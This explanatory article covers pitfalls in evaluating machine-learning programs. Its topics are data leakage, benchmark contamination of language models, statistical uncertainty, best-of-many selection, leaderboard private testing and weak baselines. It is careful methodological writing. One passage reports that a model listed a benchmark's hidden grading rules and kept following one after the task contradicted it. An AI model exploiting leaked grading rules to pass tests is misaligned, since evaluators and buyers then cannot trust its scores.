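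| Memorisation | Put copies of test rows into training, at a 10% rate | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Boundary | Split time-ordered data at random | +0.023 |

(A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training.)

Roth found that preprocessing all the data together, which textbooks warn against, usually changed the AUC by 0.005 or less. The one larger change, −0.007, made the program look slightly worse. The civil-war papers seem to contradict this, but Roth gives no separate result for filling in missing values, which can use much more information than rescaling does. Preprocessing can be harmful when it uses the outcomes. When Roth replaced each category with its average outcome, calculated from all the data, the AUC rose by 0.021.

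Choosing features on all the data added only 0.001 to the score on ordinary datasets. On 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it added 0.018 on average and up to 0.10. The coin-flip example is an extreme case, because the laboratory had 100 features per patient.

Part of the 0.04 gain from picking configurations is real, because Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one chosen at random, and the best of ten often is better. He estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size, but only about 10% at 10,000 rows. This estimate assumes that differences between seeds are pure luck, and it uses the larger of his two seed results. If the smaller one is closer to the truth, luck would account for much less of the gain. Small datasets are the most vulnerable in either case, since picking the best of ten seeds added 0.137 with 50 rows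 and 0.005 with 10,000.

Copies of test rows helped flexible programs most, because these can memorise single cases. The estimate of the effect of time came from only 14 datasets, and the effect varied a lot. On a set of credit-card transactions, it was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 in all 284,000. Roth also allowed for the possibility that a program tested in time order scores lower because it has less training data in the early rounds, even if nothing leaked before.

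Roth's ranking is a reasonable guide for clean tables of independent cases, but less so for hospital data with several X-rays per patient. Public datasets rarely include patient identifiers, so he could test leakage between related cases on only one dataset, about advertising clicks, where it added 0.01. He tested no neural networks and no features that encode the answer. He is also the sole author and develops software meant to prevent these errors. He used language models for much of the analysis and has not yet released the raw results. Somebody else should repeat the study before a buyer relies on its exact numbers.

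### Contamination in language models

A hospital can check which X-rays developers used to train its program. Checking a language model's training data is harder because it includes huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where people also post benchmark questions, answers and discussions of them. Leakage of test questions or answers into a model's training data is called contamination. It can happen in the first stage of training, on general text, or later, when developers train the model on particular tasks.

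Developers can try to filter out benchmarks by searching for matching text, but this misses paraphrases and translations. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how benchmark creators can help by putting a unique string of characters in their files, so that developers can find and remove pages containing it. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string, or if a developer doesn't look for it.

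Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its behaviour. One way is to write a new test that resembles the old one. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of school maths problems modelled on GSM8K. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. It would also do worse if the new problems were harder, so the comparison works only if the two tests are about equally difficult.

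*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested models on 89 programming tasks, both in their original form and with small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have learned the original tasks too specifically, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Even the first explanation wouldn't prove that the models had trained on the benchmark's questions, because a developer can train a model on close imitations instead.

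Another approach is to test only on questions written after the model's training data ends. Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions regularly for this reason. The evaluator has to trust the developer's cut-off date, though, and a new question may give little protection if it is an old one with new numbers. Once a question is on the web, later models can also train on it.

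Membership tests try to detect whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Many use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words, on the theory that these are higher for text it was trained on. But common phrases get high probabilities even if the model was never trained on the exact text. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such test for programming benchmarks was only 40–50% accurate, no better than guessing. The researchers' own method trains a second model on some of the benchmark, so that they know which problems it has seen, and uses its behaviour to train a detector. The detector found over 65% of 108 problems known to have been in StarCoder-7B's training data. Other membership tests check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. These tests can limit false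 alarms precisely, but they work only if the model learned the questions in the published order.

The clearest evidence that test data got into a model is that it writes out test questions nobody gave it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes experiments on four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The experimenters gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next questions in the test set, with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced a typing error. Counting only complete matches, it recited 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% and under 1%, respectively.

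A match this long is very hard to explain without contamination, but the lack of one proves little, because a model may have learned the answer even if it doesn't recite the question word for word. Some shorter questions can also match by accident. For example, all four models appeared to recite about 13% of a benchmark built from pairs of nearly identical sentences.

Contamination can also involve hidden grading rules. On a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, though the instructions didn't mention them. Choir ranges are fairly standard, so this could be a good guess. But the model listed hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on only 1. Schaeffer and Räuker had earlier found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after they changed the task to contradict it,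 which is harder to explain as guessing.

### How much contamination adds

An evaluator who finds contamination still doesn't know how much of the score to discount. Zhao and colleagues report that StarCoder-7B solved the 108 test problems that had leaked into its training data at 4.9 times the rate of the others, but widely copied problems may also be easier. An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by controlling which problems go into the training data.

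Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, invented 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. A private list determined the right answer, so a model that hadn't seen the list could only guess and would score 25%. Singh trained two versions of each model, each with the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was nearly as large when the tasks were reworded, so rewording a leaked benchmark doesn't remove the advantage of having seen its answers. When Singh changed the tasks' structure, the gain was still 2.8 to 5.6 points.

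The size of the effect Singh found doesn't carry over directly to real benchmarks, because he repeated each piece of information 32 times and nobody could have reasoned out the answers. A model can often solve a real maths problem without having seen it. Singh also describes *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which found that the effect of including a maths test in the training data depended on the number of copies.

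Xiao and Cheng (2026) estimated a larger effect in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They found that leaking the test set raised accuracy by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, using 74 models trained with known amounts of contamination. As a check, they trained a model only on the legitimate training questions, and their method correctly did not flag it as contaminated. They concluded that contamination was mostly uniform across 47 public models, so it raised the scores without changing the order.

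*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates the average scores of its four base models over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base drops by 16.6 points, from 85.2 to 68.6, and moves from first place to last. The others lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This adjustment is too harsh, because it assumes that the model couldn't have solved any question it had seen on its own. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.66%, which is the share of problems it did not recite, so it solved all of those. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not recite, compared with 91% overall. It may have seen some of these as well, so 86% may be too high. The experiment shows convincingly that the test was contaminated, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

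The two conclusions about rankings are compatible. Xiao and Cheng say that contamination changes the order when some models have much more of it than others, and these four models differed greatly in how contaminated they were. A buyer comparing a few models can't assume that they are all equally contaminated.

### The checks in order

1. **Set the test cases aside before anyone explores the data.** If the program is meant for future strangers, put each patient entirely on one side and use later patients for the test. Someone outside the team should keep the test cases.
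2. **Search for duplicates across the split.** Include near-duplicates, such as cropped or rescaled versions of the same X-ray.
3. **Ask when each feature becomes available.** Go through the list with someone who knows how the records come about. If removing one feature makes the score collapse, find out why, but remember that it may be a legitimate clue.
4. **Fit everything on the training data alone.** That includes scaling, filling in missing values, and choosing features, configurations and the moment to stop.
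5. **Shuffle the diagnoses and rerun the whole procedure.** The average AUC over several runs should fall to about 0.5. In the coin-flip example, the program would still look almost perfect, which exposes the mistake. This test won't catch antibiotics as a feature, because shuffling also breaks their link with the diagnosis.
6. **For a language model, look for contamination and write private questions.** Ask the developer about cut-off dates and filtering, and see whether the model recites the benchmark. If it does, don't rely on the score. If it doesn't, still test it on recent, unpublished cases from your own work, and find out whether the developer keeps what you send.
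7. **Run the final test on the sealed cases.** If the result is surprisingly good, go through these checks again before announcing it. When the decision is important enough to wait for, freeze the program and test it on patients who arrive afterwards, whose X-rays and diagnoses could not have been in the training data.

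## Allowing for chance and for repeated tries

Even without data leakage, a score depends partly on which patients happened to come in. A different 1,000 patients would have given a slightly different score, and the hospital can use the test results it already has to estimate how much the score would typically vary.

Suppose the program has a probability *p* of being right about each new X-ray. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each result then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent results has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. The measured score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide for people who test language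 models, therefore recommends publishing the standard error with every score, so that readers can work out a 95% interval:

| | Result | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 0.75 points | 92.5% to 95.5% |
| Ill patients caught | 70 of 100 (70%) | 4.6 points | 61% to 79% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 30 of 900 (3.3%) | 0.6 points | 2.2% to 4.5% |

The catch rate is much less certain than the accuracy because it depends on only 100 ill patients. Testing more healthy people would narrow the interval for accuracy but not the one for the catch rate. To halve the catch rate's interval, the hospital would need to test four times as many ill patients. But even the top of that interval, 79%, is below the 85% in the hospital's written claim, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

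These intervals allow only for chance in which patients came in, not for wrong labels or different patients next winter.

### Cases that come in groups

The formula assumes that the results on different X-rays are independent. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays come from 250 patients, four each. The program might misread all four X-rays of a patient with an unusual chest. If each patient has *m* X-rays, and the results on two X-rays of the same patient have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.5, this factor is 2.5. The 1,000 X-rays give only as much information as 1,000/2.5 = 400 independent ones, and the interval for accuracy widens to about 91.7% to 96.3%. If ρ were 1, the hospital would in effect have 250 X-rays.

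Language-model benchmarks often have this problem. DROP, for example, asks many questions about each passage. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points for one model's score, but Miller got 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping of questions by passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured what happens when testers get more questions by varying the same few. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by filling in templates, and recorded a small language model's score on each draw. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10. The simple 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

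Grouping matters less when the groups are more alike. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and a typical program's results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

A tester with few groups can't estimate the correlation from them. When Qiu took all 40 tasks from one project, a standard method for grouped data gave intervals that never contained the true score. To fix this, Qiu estimates the correlation from other programs' earlier results on the same benchmark. A buyer should be similarly cautious about a program tested by its builders on 10,000 X-rays from two hospitals. The builders may know precisely how well it works in those two hospitals but have little idea how much results differ between hospitals.

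### Small test sets

The simple formula also fails when there are few cases. If a program gets 19 of 20 cases right, the formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the program could never make a mistake.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests of programs whose true accuracy they knew. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the simple interval for large samples.) With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software can calculate. If *z* = 1.96 and *p* is the measured score, it runs from

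(*p* + *z*²/2*n* − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For 19 out of 20, this gives 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely works about as well.

Miller, like Bowyer and colleagues, accepts the simple formula for tests with thousands of independent questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For the hospital's score of 70 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 60% to 78%, almost the same as before. The choice of formula matters most for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%.

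### Comparing two programs

Suppose a rival program, B, gets 92% on the same 1,000 X-rays where program A got 94%. If the hospital knows only the two scores, it has to combine their standard errors, which gives √(0.75² + 0.86²) = 1.14 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is then −0.2 to 4.2 points, so B might be just as good.

The hospital can do better if it has the result for each X-ray:

| | B right | B wrong |
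|---|---|---|
| A right | 905 | 35 |
| A wrong | 15 | 45 |

The programs got the same result on 950 X-rays, many of them presumably easy or hopeless for any program. A's lead comes from the other 50, where A was right on 35 and the other program on 15. The difference between the programs on each X-ray is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is 50/1,000 − 0.02² = 0.0496. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.70 points, so the interval is 0.6 to 3.4 points and A is very probably better. The hospital can get this extra precision without testing more X-rays, but only if the builders hand over each program's answer for each X-ray.

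Miller invents a case in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on one benchmark and trails by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Only the first model's lead is hard to explain by chance, although someone counting wins would choose the second model. That lead comes from 5,000 questions, while one of the other benchmarks has only 164 questions and the third has 250 questions translated into several languages.

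Miller also shows how to plan such a comparison. Under his example's assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

### Variation between runs

Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so running the same code twice produces two different programs. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych in which changing only the random seed led to statistically significant differences in the scores of leading methods.

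A hospital that buys one finished program and never retrains it needs to know only how good that program is, not how much scores vary between training runs. But builders who claim that their training method is better than another, or who plan to retrain the program every year, should run the training several times and report all the scores. If five runs of the old method score between 91.8% and 94.0%, a single run of a new method that scores 94% is weak evidence that the new method is better.

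Language models add another kind of variation, because they can answer the same question differently each time. A tester can ask each question several times and average the scores. Miller calculates that if the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against making the model less random just to get steadier scores, since that changes the program being tested.

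### The best of many tries

Suppose the builders train 20 variants that are all truly 92% accurate, test each on 1,000 X-rays and report the best score. Each score has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000) = 0.86 percentage points. The best score is below a given value only if all 20 scores are. If each score has probability *F* of being below that value and their errors are independent, the best score has probability *F*²⁰ of being below it. The best of 20 is therefore about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, or 1.6 points, so the builders would report about 93.6%.

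| Variants tried | Best accuracy on 1,000 X-rays (all truly 92%) | Best catch rate on 100 ill patients (all truly 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 93.0% | 75% |
| 20 | 93.6% | 78% |
| 100 | 94.1% | 81% |

The gain grows slowly with the number of tries, but it is proportional to the standard error, so it is much larger on a small test. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this gain. The interval around 93.6% runs from 92.1% to 95.1% and just misses the true value.

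In practice the gain is usually smaller, because variants tested on the same X-rays tend to get the same ones wrong. If every pair of scores has correlation *r*, some of the luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so picking the best gains nothing from it. The gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it, and the best score is about 92.8%. When the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is real, as in Roth's comparison of configurations. The builders can find out how much by testing the best-scoring variant on new X-rays.

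### Using the same test set again and again

Builders usually look at a score, change the program and test it again on the same data, so each score influences what they try next. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores much faster than picking the best of a fixed list of variants.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a team submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54%. If the team reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, the sets will score about 51.3% on average. If it then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sets, it will get about 60% right, and with 500 sets it would get about 71%. Because the team never read the questions, it would still get about 50% on new ones.

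Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). A separate program keeps the test set (the "holdout") and answers the builders' queries about it. For each query, it compares the results on the training data and the test set. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports only the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test cases. Otherwise, it reports the test result with some random noise added. The noise hides most of the small differences that the random guessers exploit. The builders can then make many more queries before the test set becomes unreliable, but their scores are less precise and somebody else has to hold the data.

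### How much harm reuse has done

By 2019, researchers had been comparing programs on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels. Programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

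Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the old test was an unlikely explanation for the lower scores, and that the new images were probably a little harder. Reuse should have inflated the scores of later programs most, because their builders had the most earlier results to learn from. But the better programs, which were mostly later ones, tended to lose slightly less. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. The researchers could not rule out that reuse had inflated every program's score by the same amount.

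Gencoglu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this research. They say that most researchers in effect tune their programs on the test set, and cite a similar drop that Recht's group found on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Researchers do tune on test sets, but the drop is poor evidence that this did much harm, because each one-point gain on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to a 1.7-point gain on the new one.

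*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy to the replication itself. Recht and colleagues had tried to make the new images as easy as the old ones by matching the share of crowd workers who agreed with each label. About ten workers judged each image, so the measured share depended partly on chance. The new images came from an unfiltered pool with many confusing pictures, so a new image that most workers accepted was more likely to owe its high share to chance than an old image with the same share.

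Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, those coins match the rigged ones on the recorded flips, but they are still fair. The best-of-many effect appears here again because the replicators selected images using a noisy measurement and then relied on that same measurement.

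Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, and the workers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. They couldn't separate the effect of reuse from that of other differences between the two sets of images. Unless those differences made the new images easier, reuse accounts for at most a few points of the drop.

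The large test set is probably one reason for this. The 95% interval for the best program on the original images was 82.5% to 83.2%, so even the best of 1,000 equally good programs would have gained only about half a point by luck. Recht and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Researchers may build only on clear improvements, which resembles a contest rule called the Ladder that limits how much competitors can learn from the test set. The programs that researchers train may also be too similar for them to find many lucky ones by picking the best scores.

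Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, provides a more direct check. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data throughout a contest, but the final ranking depends on another part that they can't query. Both parts usually come from the same source, which avoids the difficulty of recreating old data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores across many contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Unlike a company that wants a high public score, though, competitors have a reason not to chase the visible score, because they know the hidden part decides the prize.

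### A leaderboard with private tries

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test many models privately and publish only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

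Two identical copies of one model, submitted under different names to test the effect of luck, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising, but a company could have published only the higher score. Two different versions of a model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

It is less clear how much a company can gain this way. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report a gain in the best score of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In their experiment, the scores were uncertain by 20 points either way, which means a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score roughly 20 points too high by chance. Any larger gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

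Such differences may still be limited to one kind of test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejects the claim of a 100-point gain and says the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. It also says it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies can't just report their highest test score. The software developer Simon Willison objects that a company can still test dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

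Willison is right about the incentive, but how much luck remains in the published score depends on which votes it includes. If it includes votes cast before the company made its choice, it is too high on average. If the operators count only votes cast after the release, that luck disappears, and any remaining advantage reflects a real ability to please Arena voters. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

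The Arena results are compatible with those from ImageNet, where chance moved a score by a few tenths of a point but programs differed by many points. On the Arena, chance can move a model past several of its neighbours in the ranking. Before trusting a ranking, a buyer should compare the gaps between programs with the standard error and ask how many tries each developer had.

### What to report

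The builders should report every run, including the ones they abandoned, and say how many variants they tried. A change to the metric, prompt or exclusion rules also counts as a try if somebody saw the test score before making it. They should give each score an uncertainty interval that accounts for groups of related cases. Most importantly, they should choose the final program on one set of data and then test it once on data that nobody has used.

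The hospital can calculate in advance how large that last test has to be. If a program truly catches 90% of ill patients, a test with about 360 of them has an 80% chance of giving a Wilson interval entirely above 85%. With one patient in ten ill, that means about 3,600 patients. The report might read like this, again with invented numbers:

> We trained 20 variants and chose the one that was most accurate (93.6%) on 1,000 X-rays set aside for this purpose. The appendix lists all 20 scores. We then tested the chosen variant once, on one X-ray from each of 3,600 later patients. It caught 310 of the 360 who had pneumonia (86%, 95% interval 82% to 89%) and wrongly flagged 108 of the 3,240 who didn't (3.3%, interval 2.8% to 4.0%).

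The hospital wrote "at least 85%" in its claim but did not specify whether the measured rate or the whole interval had to reach it. This program passes only under the first rule. The hospital should choose the rule before it sees the result. If the program fails and the builders use these patients' results to improve it, they will need new patients for the next final test.

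## Comparing with a fair alternative

Even if a hospital knows a program's accuracy to within a percentage point, it can't decide whether to buy the program without knowing how well the alternatives work. Researchers call such an alternative a baseline. The table below lists several baselines for the 1,000 test X-rays, 100 of which come from patients with pneumonia. The last column counts each missed case as 20 false alarms, as the hospital does. The figures for the simple model are invented.

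| | Ill caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 0 | 0 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Flag everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 900 |
| Simple model: age, temperature, blood oxygen | 65 | 80 | 88.5% | 780 |
| Night-shift doctors | 80 | 45 | 93.5% | 445 |
| Program, original threshold | 70 | 30 | 94% | 630 |
| Program, lower threshold | 90 | 110 | 88% | 310 |

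An evaluator should start with the trivial rules, because they take no work to build. Calling every X-ray healthy is 90% accurate, so the program's 94% is less impressive than it sounds. When missing a case does this much harm, flagging everyone is the harder trivial rule to beat, even though it is only 10% accurate.

The next baseline is a simple statistical model, such as logistic regression on a few measurements that nurses already take. Builders often skip this comparison because they expect their model to do much better. In the civil-war studies, though, complex methods performed almost no better than logistic regression once Kapoor and Narayanan had removed the leakage.

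The next comparisons are with the best existing program and the people now doing the job. The program is more accurate than the night-shift doctors, but its errors do more harm than theirs at the original threshold and less at the lower one. Comparing the doctors with the program at its lower threshold is still a little unfair to them, because the hospital could also ask them to report more borderline cases. A fairer test would set the program's threshold so that it raises 45 false alarms, as the doctors do, and check whether it catches more than the 80 patients they catch.

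### Equal tuning

Most learned programs have settings that people choose, such as the size of the network or the wording of a prompt. Builders may spend weeks adjusting their own program and then run a rival's once with its default settings. Some of the resulting lead is real improvement that similar adjustments could have given the rival, and some is luck. As calculated earlier, the best of 20 equally good variants scores about 1.6 points too high on 1,000 X-rays, so a team that tries 20 variants of its own method and one of the rival's can expect a lead of about that size even if the methods are equally good.

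A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tries, the same data for choosing the best try, and a similar amount of computing. An unfair comparison can also make a new program look worse than it is. If a hospital tries a new program for an afternoon and compares it with a system that its staff have been adjusting for five years, the hospital may reject the better one.

### Weak baselines in published research

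The error can be far larger than a few points. Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change in space and time. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper that did this for fluids and compared the network's speed with a standard solver's. They found 82 such papers, and 76 of them claimed that the network was faster.

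McGreivy and Hakim checked those 76 papers against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers break it when they time a fast but rough network against a solver on a very fine grid. The same solver could also run many times faster on a coarse grid, with less accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that the network is the faster method. The second rule is to compare against a solver that is efficient for the equation. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule.

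They then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten papers, and the standard solver did better in seven. One network that was supposedly 1,000 times faster than the standard solver turned out to be 7 times faster. Another went from 80 times faster to slightly slower, and a third from 12 times faster to at least 35 times slower.

The ten papers weren't a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited work on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. Standard solvers may do especially well on such problems. McGreivy and Hakim also judged the papers' fairness themselves, though they gave a paper the benefit of the doubt when unsure. Three of the ten networks still outperformed standard solvers in a fair comparison, so machine learning can be useful for these problems.

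Researchers also tend to leave out comparisons they would lose. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 papers on a related technique that experts know is slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of the 60 abstracts mentioned relative speed, compared with 61 of the 76 abstracts from papers that claimed to beat standard solvers.

Earlier reviews found weak baselines in other fields. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) examined neural recommender systems, which choose the films or products to show a customer. It compared systems from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 with one consistent set of simple baselines. Simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural systems that could be reproduced. One of these simple methods just recommends what customers with similar histories chose. *A Metric Learning Reality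 Check* (2020) tested programs that learn to judge how alike two images are, and found that most of the claimed progress over older methods disappeared under equal conditions. Both reviews cover programs from before 2021, so they are better evidence of how the mistake arises than of how common it is now.

### Finding out what produced a gain

Even when a program beats a fair baseline, its builders can be wrong about why. An ablation tests this by removing one part at a time, retraining the program and measuring how much the score drops.

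Suppose a new program for detecting pneumonia scores 94% and the old one scored 91%. The new one uses a larger network, twice as many training X-rays, and a step that crops each picture to the lungs. It scores 93.8% without the larger network, 93.9% without the cropping, and 91.4% with the old number of X-rays. Most of the gain came from the extra data, which the old program could also use.

Ablations can mislead too. If two parts do the same job, removing either one alone changes little, even if removing both would do a lot of damage. Settings that suit the whole program may not suit the reduced one, so the builders should retune after each removal. They also need several training runs, because a drop of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance.

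### Disputed gains in mathematical reasoning

In 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning had made language models much better at mathematics. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and the procedure makes similar answers more likely.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many of these models again under the same conditions. They tuned the sampling settings separately for each model and averaged ten runs on the small exams. AIME 2024, a popular one, has only 30 questions, and a model's score could vary by up to 15 points with the random seed and by up to 8 points with the computer. Some of their average scores, in per cent:

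| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| After Open-RS1 training | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| After DeepScaleR training | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| After Oat-Zero training | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several exams, but the retest found no significant gain. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning helped the Qwen base models more. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH-500 but still scored below the version that Qwen's developers had released. Its gain on AIME 2024 did not carry over to the next year's exam. Training on worked solutions gave more reliable gains, but that comparison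 isn't equal either, because larger models had supplied the solutions.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that most understated how good the model was before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly. Wrong answer formats, unsuitable sampling settings and short length limits can lower the starting score, and training may then merely teach the model to cope with them. Prabhu also worked on the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two critiques aren't independent.

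*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, replaced the checker with a coin flip, so that wrong answers were as likely to earn a reward as right ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. This was in effect an ablation of all information about which answers were right, and about three-quarters of the gain remained. Random rewards didn't help the Llama and OLMo models tested.

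One of several explanations researchers have proposed is that the baseline was understated. Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4%, but the retest gave 64.3%, which would make the random-reward model's 70.8% a gain of only 6.5 points. This compares scores from two different test set-ups, though, and the trained model might also have scored higher in the better one. Checking this would require testing both models in the same set-up.

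Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in its training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic, training reliably improved the Qwen model only when the rewards were correct. They also found that putting the questions in Qwen's chat format lowered the model's score before training with rewards, and that much of the apparent gain from that training only recovered this loss.

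Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of the training method that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. This Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, 60.9% of answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. If these two rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score only to 60.9%, so more frequent code explains at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained.

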